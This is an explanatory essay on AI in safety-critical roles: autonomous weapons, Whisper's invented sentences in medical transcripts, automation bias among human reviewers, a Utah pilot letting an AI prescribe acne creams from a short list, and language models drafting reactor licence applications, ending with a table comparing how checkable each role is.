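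The legal dispute is unresolved. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms of use. Neither court based its ruling on whether Claude could choose targets reliably. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major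 rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### What a human reviewer adds

Many proposals for using AI in dangerous work depend on a person to approve the output. That person can start following the system's recommendations without question, which is called automation bias. Cummings expects this in weapon control because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure soon become mentally overloaded.

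Experiments show that wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct about 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%. People without special training also miss errors, as the graders in Zhou and colleagues' study did.

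Human reviewers catch only some of a model's errors. If a model is wrong in 4% of cases and the reviewer notices half of the errors, 2% of cases will still contain an error, and the reviewer may also overrule some correct answers. Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when the model is more accurate. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day from a model that errs once in a thousand will see an error only about once a month. A hospital can plant known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. It can also have them make their own decision before they see the model's answer, but that takes nearly as long as doing the work without a model.

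US medical regulation gives this kind of review some weight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The mammogram experiment suggests that doctors who can review advice don't always do so.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

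Errors in a doctor's notes can be much harder to notice than a wrong rating. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues measured this in 2024 with more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, according to Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

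If 1% of clips contained an invented passage and errors were independent, the transcript of a medical appointment that produced 100 clips would have a 63% chance of containing at least one invented passage and a 32% chance of containing a harmful one. Transcripts of patients without aphasia would probably contain fewer invented passages, since these patients pause less.

Part of Whisper is a language model that produces words to match a sound, so it produces likely words, such as "thank you for watching", even when the sound contains no speech. The current version still does this. Zolkepli found that it produced words for 26 of 42 clips of an empty room and 97% of 600 clips of music, but the rate depends heavily on the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which the same version produced text for 40% of recordings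 without speech.

Ordinary tests can miss the fault because their makers usually cut recordings down to the parts with speech. Zolkepli looked for clear failures in two collections that both draw on YouTube, and found them in 0.4% of clips in the collection cut to speech and 55% of clips in the uncut one. A recorder left running in a consulting room captures coughs, typing and long silences, so a hospital that relied on tests using only speech would badly underestimate the problem.

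Developers have tried to train Whisper to output no text when nobody is speaking by adding recordings without speech to its training data. A version adapted for Malay and trained this way produced words for only 9% of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for the standard model. But it also recovered only 41% of spoken test phrases, compared with 70%, and deleted more than half of the clips of repeated speech. Such omissions matter in medicine because leaving an allergy out of a patient's record can be as dangerous as inventing one.

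Zolkepli then added clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model had to learn whether they were present. In 33 pairs of models that differed only in these clips, adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 empty-room clips and recovered 83% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings without speech, down from nearly 100%.

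These results fit the view that training choices cause the flaw, because changing the training examples removed much of it and left the model still able to transcribe speech. Engineers can also work around the flaw by first running a separate program that detects whether anyone is speaking. That check has to happen while the audio is still available, because an invented sentence in the notes looks like any other, and a doctor can verify it only by remembering the conversation or replaying the recording.

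### Prescribing from a short list

A pilot program in Utah gives an AI more authority than a transcription tool has, but much less room to do harm. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that, since 5 October, an AI from Nolla Health has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

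The short list of drugs the AI can prescribe limits the damage from any mistake it makes. If the system can't prescribe opioids, then a hallucination, a typing error or a patient who tries to trick it can't make it prescribe one. Restricting the tools of an agent that reads strangers' emails follows the same principle. Some risks remain, because certain acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy and a rash that looks like acne may be something else. The AI still has to ask the right questions and send doubtful cases to a doctor.

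The stages also produce a little evidence. If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the rule of three supports a claim that the rate of such mistakes is at most 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6%. That may be low enough for a skin cream, but it is far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. These figures also assume that the physician notices every mistake, which automation bias makes doubtful. The programme would produce better evidence if some of the reviewing physicians decided what to prescribe before seeing the AI's choice.

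### Drafting reactor licences

Before anyone can build a nuclear reactor in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve a long analysis of what could go wrong. This paperwork also determines how people run the reactor. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, examines efforts by technology companies, nuclear suppliers and licence holders to speed up approval by having language models write these documents.

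AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to forbid that use. It argues that language models are often inaccurate, hallucinate frequently and tend to overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even a tiny error in a safety document could contribute to a catastrophe. Part of its evidence is the research that introduced SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. That is weak evidence about a tool that rewrites a document it is given. Models do add false statements to summaries, but much less often than they answer SimpleQA questions wrongly.

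Supporters say such tools could save time. In a trial by the US Energy Department, two national laboratories, Microsoft and the startup Everstar, an AI system called Gordian turned an existing safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of a licence application. The newsletter fissionstack reports in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* that this took one day, while a human team typically needs four to six weeks. It accepts that preparing these documents is a bottleneck, but complains that the industry has no records of what its AI does comparable to the strict ones it keeps of nuclear material.

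The trial also showed that the tool did not always distinguish a safety limit from an operating range, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*. Suppose operators normally keep a coolant between 700 and 750 degrees, and the safety limit is 800. An application that gave 800 as the top of the normal range would remove the margin between ordinary operation and danger. Both 750 and 800 would appear in the source document, so a program that checked only whether each number appeared there would miss the mistake. The Energy Department plans a separate tool to record and resolve such discrepancies, and wants a formal working group with the regulator.

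The model can still save time even if an engineer checks its work carefully. Spending 15 minutes comparing each of the 208 pages with the source would take 52 hours, or about six and a half working days, still much less than four weeks. This estimate holds only if the engineer compares every page and also looks for what the model left out. If the regulator's staff rely on a similar model to review the application, both models may miss the same mistake.

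### Four questions about each role

Safety-critical uses differ in whether someone has the ability and time to check the output before it takes effect, whether the system can safely decline, and how its errors compare with those of the people it replaces.

| Role | Check before the output takes effect | Time to check | Is declining safe? | Errors compared with people's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
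| Weapon that selects its own targets | None much easier than recognising the target | Often very little | Usually in a planned strike, but not in missile defence | No public comparison |
| Transcribing a medical visit | Replaying the recording | Yes, but doctors are busy | Yes, if the gap is visible | A typist would not write sentences for silence |
| Prescribing acne treatments from a short list | A physician, for the first 100 patients | Yes | Yes, the patient sees a doctor | The pilot's reviews could provide a comparison |
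| Drafting a reactor licence application | Comparing it with the source analysis | Days or weeks | Yes, an engineer writes the passage | Supporters have compared speed, not errors |

Autonomous weapons do worst on these questions, so one can support keeping language models out of them today without believing the flaws are permanent. Someone who expects training to fix hallucination can still agree that nobody has demonstrated a low enough error rate. The case for Cummings's wider ban is weaker. People planning an attack over several days have time to check the sources behind a model's intelligence summary, unlike an operator with seconds to decide. Cummings herself accepts that AI might succeed at a simple task such as striking a building on a sunny day.

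Engineers can also limit a weapon from outside, as Utah limits its prescribing AI. A commander could allow it to fire only in a set area for a set time, for example in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. This limits the harm without checking each target, but it offers little protection in a city.

Medical transcription does well on the first three questions, but Whisper's errors can still end up in patients' records. The table shows only that a check is possible. A busy clinic may not replay any recordings, and a doctor can't question an invented sentence that looks normal. For this kind of use, the useful figure is the error rate after review, measured with the clinic's actual staff and workload.

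The hardest question is how a model's errors compare with people's, since few employers record how often their staff make each kind of mistake. Average error rates wouldn't be enough to answer it, because equally frequent errors can do different amounts of harm. If one tired soldier mistakes a truck for a tank, other soldiers may still recognise the truck. A thousand drones with the same model weights could all make that mistake on the same day, and an enemy who discovered it could trigger it on purpose.
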